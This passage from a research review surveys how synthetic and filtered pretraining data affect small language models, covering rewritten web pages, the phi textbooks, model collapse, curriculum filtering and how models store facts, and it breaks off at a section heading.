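Perplexity fits the similar final results of models trained on LlamaTales-Jr and LlamaTales-GRE better than n-gram counts do. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 5 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Three existing models gave the two datasets nearly the same perplexity, 5.2 and 5.5, although LlamaTales-GRE has more than twice as many different 2-grams. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the generator, and this probably lowered both figures.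 Perplexity doesn't explain the speed of learning either, because TinyStories has the lowest perplexity of all, 3.9, and models trained on it did not learn fastest.

The imitation and statistical simplicity explanations partly overlap, since a generator's habits are one cause of predictable text. They have different implications for repetitive text written or spoken by people. If statistical simplicity is what matters, such text should be easy for a small model because its n-gram diversity is low. The imitation explanation does not imply this. Transcripts of adults talking to young children are an obvious test case.

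*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a text's intended reader from that of its author. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues had a language model divide each text into a few chunks by meaning, then keep dividing the chunks until it reached single tokens. They compared the chunk sizes with those from random splitting into at most K pieces at a time. The best fit was K = 2 for TinyStories, 3 for children's stories written by people, 4 for fiction from Reddit and 6 for modern poetry. Uncertainty per token followed the same trend.

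Both the reader and the author therefore seem to affect predictability, but the evidence for the author's effect is weak. Zhong and colleagues compared only 50 texts of each kind, and K = 3 fits TinyStories almost as well as K = 2 (errors of 0.160 and 0.144).

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, kept the content fixed by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite two billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in simpler language, one paragraph at a time. They then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text. Simplifying the text also made its words more predictable, lowering the entropy of the word frequencies from 10.58 to 9.87 bits. The experiment cannot separate the effects of readability and predictability, but it can test whether a generator's phrasing alone helps training.

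Simplifying the text gave no general advantage. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, average scores for the two versions were within a point of each other at every model size. At 28 million parameters, for example, they were 67.4 for the original text and 67.1 for the simplified. If imitation explains the success of TinyStories, what the generator writes about probably matters as well as its wording. Velasco and Roque did not score the coherence of what their models wrote, so this is only indirect evidence.

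They did find that perplexity rose less on the simplified text as models got smaller. But they measured the rise as an absolute difference, which tends to be larger for any corpus with a higher perplexity to begin with.

### Coherence is not the same as competence

Learnability ratios measure how well a model reproduces the quality of its own corpus, not how much English it has learned. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) trained models of 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on either TinyStories or BabyLM, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, Wikipedia articles and books. They tested the models' formal competence, the ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and functional competence, the ability to use language for a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

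The models trained on 160 million tokens of BabyLM passed 71% to 73% of the minimal pairs in BLiMP, a broad grammar test, while those trained on the same amount of TinyStories passed 61% to 63%. The TinyStories models stopped improving at around 64 million tokens. BabyLM is far more varied, with about 1.7 million different words in a 100-million-word corpus, while TinyStories has 250,000 in 450 million words. Low diversity can make a corpus easy to imitate, but the corpus may then lack constructions that a grammar test requires.

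After further training on each of seven functional tasks, the average gap was much smaller, between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points in favour of BabyLM. This near tie is less informative than it looks because on one task with three possible answers, every model scored between 32% and 35%, no better than guessing. Paraskeva and colleagues suggest that the simple vocabulary and uniform structure of TinyStories explain its weaker grammar results, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of each.

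The ranking of two corpora can reverse from one test to another. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared models trained on the same number of words from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose sentences average 20 words, and a 2026 version of BabyLM, whose sentences average 7.5. Models trained on BabyLM scored higher on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons, but those trained on *Britannica* scored higher in 18 of 20 on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can work out, for example, which objects are in which box after a series of moves.

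The advantage on entity tracking was less consistent. Among small models trained on 10 million words without a larger model's predictions, *Britannica* scored 3 points higher in one run and 6.5 points lower in the other.

Velasco and Roque's entity-tracking results tend in the same direction. Models trained on the original web text outperformed those trained on the simplified version at four of six sizes, scoring 26% against 18% at 58 million parameters (chance is 20%). Long, continuous documents cannot explain this difference, because both corpora consisted of the same paragraphs, one in the original wording and the other simplified. Document length might still account for the *Britannica* result, since its articles average more than 1,000 words and the separate pieces of BabyLM text average fewer than nine.

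## Textbook-style and rephrased text, and mixing it with web text

Stories in simple English can teach a small model to write coherently, but they contain few facts and almost no technical material. In 2023 a group at Microsoft that included Eldan and Li tried synthetic textbooks instead. Other researchers had models rewrite web pages as teaching material. Both kinds of text usually work best when mixed with ordinary web text, though researchers disagree about the proportions.

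### The phi models

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to write Python code. Its training text included about 6 billion tokens of web data that a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings had selected for "textbook quality". GPT-3.5 wrote another billion tokens of textbooks and exercises. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model further on coding exercises.

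On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems on the first attempt. A comparison reprinted in *Dr. Boot* (2025) gives 29.3% for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 577 billion tokens, 35.9% for a 540-billion-parameter model, and 47% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher than phi-1, at 67%. WizardCoder also scored higher on HumanEval, but phi-1 beat it on MBPP, another programming test.

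The exercises are the main reason to doubt these comparisons. They teach much the same skill that HumanEval tests, so phi-1 may have trained on problems very close to those in the test. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss this possibility, but they withheld some details of how they generated the data, so outsiders could not rebuild the corpus to check.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) moved from code to common-sense reasoning with phi-1.5. They generated about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text from 20,000 topics, and the only natural data they kept was the filtered code from phi-1. They reported results comparable to those of models five times larger. The model could also follow simple instructions without any training on instructions, which they tentatively attributed to the questions and answers in the textbooks.

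They also trained versions with web text added, and later phi models went back to mixtures. The 14-billion-parameter phi-4 combines synthetic and natural text (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that phi-4's developers acknowledge that heavy use of synthetic text can leave a model short of facts and more likely to invent them.

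Kang and colleagues tested textbooks and rewritten web pages under the same conditions, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model generated all the main synthetic corpora. Models trained only on its textbooks predicted varied human-written text clearly worse than models trained on web pages. Models trained on a mixture of one third textbooks and two thirds web text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did not. These results show that a textbook format is not enough to make synthetic text useful. They don't refute the phi results, which came from stronger generators and different tests.

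### Rewriting web pages

Rewriting starts from an existing document, so the generator does not have to supply the subject matter. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many versions of the procedure. By default, they began with web pages that a classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality. They prompted a small generator, usually the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to rewrite each page in one of four formats: a step-by-step tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a table with one question and answer, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. They then mixed the rewritten text half and half with original web pages.

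Researchers can also filter after generation. Kang and colleagues, for example, started from unfiltered web pages and removed some bad outputs with simple rules.

Rewriting usually loses some of the source. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the generator turned web pages averaging 1,243 tokens into encyclopaedia-style articles averaging 708, with a limit of 1,024. A generator may also ignore the requested format. From a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, one of Niklaus and colleagues' generators produced a "maths problem" that asks who Williams was and a "solution" that summarises his career. The FAQ made from the same page contains no questions. The table lists seven clients, but the answer based on it names eight.

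### Which formats and generators helped

Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens for each comparison and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Only the differences between scores matter here, because the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
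| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages scored 11.82. DCLM, a different web collection and the best of those tested, scored 13.77. All four mixtures beat both. Plain Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.14 in the same kind of mixture, so changing the format helped more than polishing the prose.

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that training only on synthetic text is suboptimal. The table supports this for three formats, but for maths problems, adding web text gained only 0.11 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. Rewritten text alone also beat its source pages in every format, and maths problems alone beat DCLM.

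Some of the improvement may come from practice at tasks like those in the benchmarks. On SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, the maths mixture scored 53.81 and DCLM 42.56. That difference accounts for about 0.9 points of the maths mixture's 1.5-point overall lead over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that resembles the benchmarks.

They also checked for leaked test questions by searching for shared sequences of ten words or tokens. They found 735 matching documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text and 841 in the source pages. This is reassuring about verbatim copying, but rewriting breaks up such sequences, so the check could miss a paraphrased test question.

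Beyond a certain size, larger generators brought little benefit. With the maths prompt, the average score rose from 13.80 to 15.31 when the Gemma generator grew from 270 million to one billion parameters, then fell to 14.76 at 27 billion. Kang and colleagues saw a similar plateau at a larger size. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement. The threshold probably depends on the task, since a more complicated rewriting prompt in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments worked best with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

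The choice of model family made more difference. Averaged over the four formats, text from SmolLM2 scored 16.55 and text from Qwen 3, which is the same size, scored 14.49. But Qwen 3 followed the maths prompt much more closely. It got 79% of its equations right, compared with 57% for SmolLM2. Almost all its outputs contained numbers, while 23% of SmolLM2's had none.

Niklaus and colleagues blame "template collapse", meaning that Qwen 3's outputs were too uniform. Of its 10,000 samples, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and the full set had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. But the other families don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 3 produced 1,857 different openings and scored 14.72, while Falcon 3 produced only 476 and scored 15.54. SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may explain more of its advantage.

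The choice of web text in the mixture also mattered. When the researchers rewrote low-quality pages as tutorials and mixed the tutorials with more low-quality pages, the model scored 9.63. Mixing the same tutorials with high-quality pages raised the score to 12.99, above the 11.82 for high-quality pages alone. Rewriting can therefore make use of pages that a developer would otherwise discard.

### Is synthetic data only distillation?

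Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If synthetic data helps only by distillation, a developer with the strongest existing model has little to gain from it. Abdin and colleagues say that earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4, but that phi-4 substantially surpasses GPT-4 at answering questions on science and technology. This suggests that synthetic data can do more than distill, but phi-4 also had natural data and improved post-training, which may explain some of the improvement.

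A cleaner test uses a generator that has learned from the same corpus as the student, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They first search the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and code that implements it. They then take a model already pretrained on that corpus and train it to write the second document of each pair given the first. Finally, they prompt this model with documents from across the corpus and train a fresh model on the real text and the resulting synthetic text together.

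In the smallest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had 10 billion tokens of real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Training on 200 billion tokens of different real text raised it by 5.5 points, so the synthetic data gave about 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much real data. With a budget of a trillion tokens, it gave just under half of the benefit for a 3-billion-parameter model and 58% for a 6-billion-parameter one.

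These gains can't come from a stronger generator's knowledge. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator has to identify what two related documents have in common, which ordinary pretraining on one document at a time does not require, and that its new documents present those connections in a form the next model can learn. In the smallest experiment, 15.1% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones, though the figure fell to 6.5% in the largest. The researchers did use one outside model, an existing embedding model that turns documents into lists of numbers, to find related pairs.

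Contrastive decoding achieves something similar by changing how the generator chooses its words. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) starts with a model of about 100 million parameters trained on a corpus of roughly 100 million words. An earlier, less trained version of the same kind of model serves as the "bad" model. Each possible next token gets a score:

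score = log p_good − log p_bad

The generator then samples tokens in proportion to p_good / p_bad. For example, the good model might give "food" a probability of 0.4 and "toys" 0.2, while the bad model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The ratios are 4 and 1, so if these are the only candidates, the generator writes "food" 80% of the time, compared with 67% using the good model alone. This strengthens whatever the model learned late in training. To avoid nonsense, the method excludes any token that the good model considers less than a tenth as probable as its most likely token.

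Over ten training runs, adding the contrastive text improved scores on seven tests by an average of 4.9% relative to training on the original corpus alone. Adding ordinary samples from the good model improved them by 3.0%, and the difference is not clearly significant. Contrastive text gave significantly better results on entity tracking, while ordinary samples gave slightly better results on grammar. The original corpus already included TinyStories, which a stronger model wrote, but the comparison models were trained on the same stories.

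Both experiments are evidence that synthetic data can do more than distill a stronger model. Text generated by one model can help the next model learn more from the same corpus, although it does not replace new real text.

### How rare items disappear

If developers train each new model only on the previous model's output, rare patterns gradually disappear. Shumailov and colleagues formalised this in 2023 as model collapse. It can happen even if every model learns the frequencies in its training text perfectly.

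Suppose that 2 stories in a corpus of 1,000 contain the construction "a beautiful five days". A perfect model puts the construction in each new story with a probability of 0.2%. If it writes 1,000 stories, the chance that none of them contains the construction is:

(1 − 0.002)^1000 = 0.135

A second model trained only on those stories would never see the construction. If the construction survives, the risk of losing it is the same in the next round. The table shows the approximate chance of losing an item after repeated rounds of 1,000 stories.

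| Stories containing the item at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 13.5% | 54% | 71% |
| 20 in 1,000 | almost never | 0.2% | 3% |

The average count across all possible outcomes stays at 2, because the rarer item appears in about seven stories on average in the 29% of cases where it survives ten rounds. The text loses variety even though no model is biased against rare items. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) models this kind of repeated training as a random walk and proves, under mild conditions, that the sample must keep growing from round to round to prevent collapse.

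Developers of real generators often exclude unlikely tokens, as in contrastive decoding, which removes rare items faster than in this example. But a loss need not be permanent, because a neural network can generalise to a construction it has never seen, as Misra and Mahowald's deletion experiment suggests.

Keeping the real text changes the result. Let p be the item's original share and n the number of stories written in each round. If each round replaces the last, the variance of the item's share after t rounds is roughly:

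t × p(1 − p)/n

This grows with every round. If the developer instead keeps all earlier stories and adds n new ones each time, a new batch makes up a smaller and smaller part of the corpus. The variance is then at most:

(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) × p(1 − p)/n

The sum in brackets is at most 0.65 for any number of rounds. In the example, the typical error after ten rounds of replacement is about 4.5 stories per 1,000, but with accumulation it never rises above about 1.2. The two original stories also remain in the corpus, so the construction can never disappear completely.

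*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that accumulation is the realistic case, because developers do not delete the existing web each time they train a model. It acknowledges that the share of real text is falling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, collapse is inevitable under pure replacement, but keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

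Dohmatob and colleagues found in 2024 that a tiny proportion of synthetic text can cause "strong" model collapse, meaning that adding more data stops improving the model. Kang and colleagues give the proportion as 1%, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives it as 0.1%. This finding concerns a single round of training and is compatible with the previous result, since a corpus can avoid endless drift and still teach less than real text would.

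Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence for the single-round prediction. Mixtures containing rewritten web pages did not show the predicted harm. When the data budget was large, models trained on a mixture with one third rewritten text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Mixtures with textbooks written from scratch often did worse, as the theory predicts. The theory rests on simplified models, and its language experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, so Kang and colleagues' larger experiments are better evidence about practical pretraining.

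### How much synthetic text to use

The best proportion depends on the kind of text and on how researchers measure success.

| Source | Synthetic text | Student size | Best or chosen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Encyclopaedia-style rewrites | 200 million to 1 billion | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Textbooks | 200 million to 1 billion | Often under 5% for small runs, more for larger ones |
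| *Contrastive Decoding* | Contrastive samples | 100 million | 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | New related documents | 3 to 6 billion | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Four teaching formats | 1.2 billion | 60% to 80% |

The gap between 30% and 80% matters less than it seems to. In their detailed search, Kang and colleagues tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, and in their main experiments rewritten text did about equally well at 33% and 67%. Niklaus and colleagues' scores rose only slightly, from 15.8 at 30% to 16.8 at 80%. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted human-written text, which naturally favours mixes with more human-written text, while Niklaus and colleagues used question-based benchmarks that suit their formats. For rewritten text, anything from about a third to two thirds looks reasonable on this evidence. For textbooks written from scratch by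 a small generator, a third is probably too much unless the training run is large.

All these experiments mixed in real text and tested only one round of generation, so they don't show what proportion of synthetic text would be safe over many rounds.

An average score can also hide losses on individual tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained only on the four rewritten formats scored between 6.05 and 6.99, and adding web text raised this to between 7.38 and 7.71. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limited variety of synthetic text. But even without rewriting, the high-quality web pages scored only 7.51, compared with 8.95 for the low-quality pages and 9.25 for DCLM, so selecting pages for their educational value had already removed much of what helps with this test.

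## How the corpus sets what a model knows and how it stores it

Some researchers add material to a corpus or remove it to see which omissions limit what the model knows. The wording of the corpus also matters, because a model can recite a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it.

### Leaving material out

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text limited to what US elementary schools teach, up to Grade 5 (about age 11). They started from FineWeb-Edu and removed documents with concepts, facts or vocabulary that schools teach later. The remaining corpus, LittleCurriculum, has 88 billion tokens.

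They filtered in stages. Using published ratings of the age at which people learn each word, they discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words had a rating above 12. They then had Gemini sort a sample of documents into grade bands. Sorting all 6.95 billion documents this way would have cost about $46 million, so they used the sample to train two cheaper classifiers and applied those instead. A search for mathematical notation such as exponents removed another 0.1%. Finally, they scored each word w:

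score(w) = log₂(rate of w in text above Grade 5 / rate of w in text up to Grade 5)

A word that is eight times as common in the harder text scores 3. The researchers made a blocklist of the highest-scoring words and used it to trim the corpus to its final size.

LittleCurriculum is a filtered corpus rather than a generated one, although in the last phase of training about 9% of the mix was text that Gemini had rewritten to an elementary-school level, most of it mathematics. In a test on 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, the filter rejected every passage above Grade 5, but it also rejected about 65% of the elementary-school passages, mostly the longer and wordier ones.

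Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model, LittleLearner, on this corpus, and a control model of the same size and design on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. When they asked what gravity is, LittleLearner called it "the force that pulls everything down". When they asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, LittleLearner described "a cat with two faces", while the control answered correctly. LittleLearner's wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

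LittleLearner and the control did about equally well on elementary-school mathematics, but LittleLearner fell far behind above Grade 5. At 2 billion parameters, LittleLearner solved 1.1% of the harder problems on the first attempt, and the control solved 4.6%. When the researchers made every digit a separate token, the control's score rose to 10.3% and LittleLearner's only to 1.8%. The two sets of problems have almost the same reading grade (5.3 and 5.4), so difficult wording doesn't explain the gap.

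Li and colleagues let the 5-billion-parameter models try each problem 1,024 times to test whether LittleLearner had the missing skills but seldom showed them. Both models gained almost nothing after about 100 attempts, and LittleLearner stayed well behind the control on Grade 8 problems. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gap. According to the main text, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the control, but according to the appendix it solved about two thirds as many.

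The researchers then tried three ways to restore the missing abilities. First, they trained both models at 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger versions of LittleLearner did better on elementary-school problems and somewhat better on those from Grades 6 and 7, many of which still rely on arithmetic, but they stayed near zero on Grade 8. At 0.6 billion parameters, LittleLearner beat its control on elementary-school problems, but this advantage disappeared at larger sizes. The researchers attribute the advantage to the small model not having to use its limited capacity for algebra and calculus, which fits the knapsack account that Gu and colleagues gave for biographies.

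The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In their method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely relative to the failures. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 of 16 attempts about 85% of the time (0.99^16). They therefore kept selecting problems that the current model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16.

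Post-training, which also included some ordinary training on worked examples, helped both models with elementary-school problems. Above Grade 5 it helped the control much more, and LittleLearner did no better when its practice problems included harder ones. This is what one would expect from a method that strengthens solutions a model already finds occasionally. More pretraining on middle-school text might still fill the gap, but Li and colleagues leave that to future work.

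Finally, the researchers put three worked solutions in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 36.8% on elementary-school problems but barely changed on harder ones, from 6.0% to 5.9%. Written explanations of the method had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a 5-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn much from a prompt.

Training on a filtered corpus did not give LittleLearner the skills of a typical eleven-year-old. It did better at dividing by two-digit numbers than at dividing by one-digit numbers, which children learn first. The control's skills didn't follow the order in which children learn them either, so the filter is probably not the cause.

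LittleLearner's failure seems to conflict with Misra and Mahowald's deletion experiment. The results probably differ because Misra and Mahowald's models could still learn from constructions related to the deleted one, whereas LittleLearner's filter removed Grade 8 mathematics along with most of the material leading up to it. The partial gains in Grades 6 and 7 fit this explanation, since elementary-school arithmetic includes related problems.

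### Adding one per cent

If a model has a gap because text is missing from its training corpus, adding that text should close the gap. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this on grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored below chance on nine of the 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP.

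For each of the nine sentence types, the researchers gave a generator model a template of the grammatical sentence, a genre and a few required words, and asked for a natural document containing such a sentence. These documents replaced 1% of the corpus, or a million tokens, but included only about 3,000 sentences of the target type. For comparison, they trained another model on a corpus with 1% untargeted synthetic text.

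The example pairs in the table are invented, with the grammatical sentence first. The scores are percentages of pairs passed.

| Type of pair | Web text only | With untargeted text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only boys who Ann likes ever sing" / "Boys who only Ann likes ever sing" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "Each boy was there singing" / "There was each boy singing" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
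| "Ann knows what boys that sing need" / "Ann knows that boys that sing need" | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| "Should Ann ever sing?" / "Ann should ever sing" | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| "It's herself who Ann praised" / "It's herself who praised Ann" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| "Who has Ann's visiting Spain upset?" / "Who has Ann's visiting upset Spain?" | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| "Ann broke whose cup?" / "Whose did Ann break cup?" | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
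| "Which boys had Ann hired and Sue fired?" / "Which had Ann hired boys and Sue fired?" | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
| "Girls who like Tom praised themselves" / "Girls who like Tom praised himself" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Targeted text raised eight of the nine scores, but only four of those eight ended clearly above chance. Two ended within about two points of chance, and two were still below it. The last type in the table did not improve.

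Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score for each corpus, so some of the smaller gains could be noise. The models trained on text for the other eight types show roughly how much scores vary. On questions like "Should Ann ever sing?", those models scored between 19.2% and 38.3%, and the highest of these scores is not far below the targeted model's 44.2%. On the "It's herself" pairs, they scored between 28.1% and 50.8%, so the targeted model's 78.9% is very unlikely to be chance.

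In the "It's herself" experiment, even a hundredth of the usual dose, or about 30 example sentences, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6% on the same pairs, so the composition of the corpus matters more than its size for a pattern this rare.

The small model may have learned something quite shallow, though. After "It's herself who", the grammatical sentence continues with a noun and the ungrammatical one with a verb, so a model could pass by learning which kind of word comes next, without learning whom "herself" refers to. The type that stayed difficult has no such shortcut. In "Girls who like Tom praised themselves", the model has to match "themselves" with the distant noun "Girls" and ignore the nearer "Tom". Renduchintala and Bhatia also suspect that the distance and the distracting noun make this type hard, and suggest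 that learning it may take many more examples.

Average scores across all 67 types stayed the same or rose slightly, but some individual scores fell. Adding questions like "Ann broke whose cup?" lowered accuracy on irregular participles used as adjectives from 91.4% to 74.1%.

### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, held the facts constant and changed how the text presented them. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, with one sentence per attribute, filling in one of about 50 templates for each sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later gives her subject of study as communications and her employer as Meta.

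The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch only on biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The training data included biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

When the corpus had only one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered those questions correctly but got only 9.7% right for the other half. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

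| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

Five orders of the same sentences helped more than five wordings in the same order, although people often cite this experiment as evidence for paraphrasing. The reason is the text that comes before each fact. In the standard order, the employer comes fifth, after the birth date, birth city, university and subject. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible cities, or 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the chance that anyone else shares both of Anya's is less than 1%. The model can therefore predict her employer from her birth date and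 city just as well as from her name, and the training loss doesn't favour using the name, even though a question supplies only the name.

When the order varies, the employer sometimes has only the name before it, so the model can lower its loss there only by linking the employer directly to the name. The results for single biographies fit this account, because the model did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name.

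Allen-Zhu and Li checked the explanation with probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token. They kept the pretrained network fixed, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained a linear classifier:

score for employer k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of activations at one position, and training finds the weights w_k and b_k that make the correct employer score highest. Because the classifier can only weight and add the activations, if the probe succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to identify the employer.

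In a model trained on one biography per person, probes placed just before each attribute could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token right before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. After training on five shuffled wordings of each biography, probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

In a second test, the model was given only a person's name. Across versions of the corpus, the accuracy of these name probes closely tracked the accuracy of the answers. This is good evidence that varied text leads the model to store facts with the name. The close match is less surprising, because name probes and question answering after fine-tuning both test whether a small amount of extra training can get from a name to a fact.

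Not every fact needs several versions, because variety in part of a corpus can evidently teach a model a way of storing facts that it then applies to similar facts elsewhere. The researchers added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five shuffled wordings each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on the people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect.

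Including the questions in pretraining also worked. A model pretrained on biographies of everyone, mixed with questions about half of them, correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person's biography had only one wording. But questions made up 80% of that mix, far more than a developer would normally use.

### Later tests of the storage result

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning has to cover enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed a kind of fact, but doesn't have to revisit every fact. Extraction improves when the model sees more wordings in pretraining. This could explain why questions about celebrities also helped with other people.

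Experiments on ordinary documents give less clear-cut results. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued training existing models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 36 new computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. With small batches, models of 7 billion parameters or more improved for about 20 repetitions of the original text and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, the improvement lasted for about 40 exposures. At 1 billion parameters, paraphrasing made results slightly worse.

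The benefit of paraphrasing also depended on batch size, the number of passages a model processes before each parameter update. The benefit had mostly disappeared at a batch size of 256, probably because the other text in a large batch already prevents overfitting. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why paraphrases helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which used batches of 96, but made factual learning worse in the 2024 experiments of Chang and colleagues, which used batches of 2,048. Batch size can't explain why paraphrasing helped a model with 124 million parameters but not one with a billion. However, the two models' training also differed in other ways. The smaller model trained only on biographies, over hundreds of passes, while the larger one saw each document about 100 times, mixed with other text.

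Models learned more from a document rewritten as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers than from paraphrases of it. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in a test that closely copied the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same number of tokens about the documents for each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required combining facts rose from 41.3% to 41.7% with paraphrases and to 50.9% with the new formats alone. Accuracy on single facts rose from 34.3% to 37.5% with paraphrases and to 42.3% with the new formats. The new formats contained the tested phrases less often than the paraphrases did, so direct copying doesn't explain the gain. Larger generator models did not write more useful versions, which fits the plateau that Niklaus and colleagues found for rewritten web pages.

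In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether the way knowledge is stored matters in models trained on real text, using 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. For example, if "crab" replaces Europe, it becomes the answer for both Paris and Munich. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places without stating the rule, then tested it on the rest.

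Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations at the place's name. Across 70 relations, probe accuracy correlated strongly with success on the new task, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model (1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original answers, how often the names appear in pretraining text, and the size of each relation. The model's mistakes also fit this pattern. If the model gave Munich the word for Asia, Asia was often among the probe's top guesses for Munich.

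These correlations extend the biography result to real knowledge, but Mehri and Schütze did not change the pretraining text, so they can't show why some relations were easier to read than others. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the text, but only for invented people described in a uniform format. Together, the two studies make it likely that varied text makes real facts more usable, though nobody has yet shown both results in the same model.

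### Brackets and logic before text

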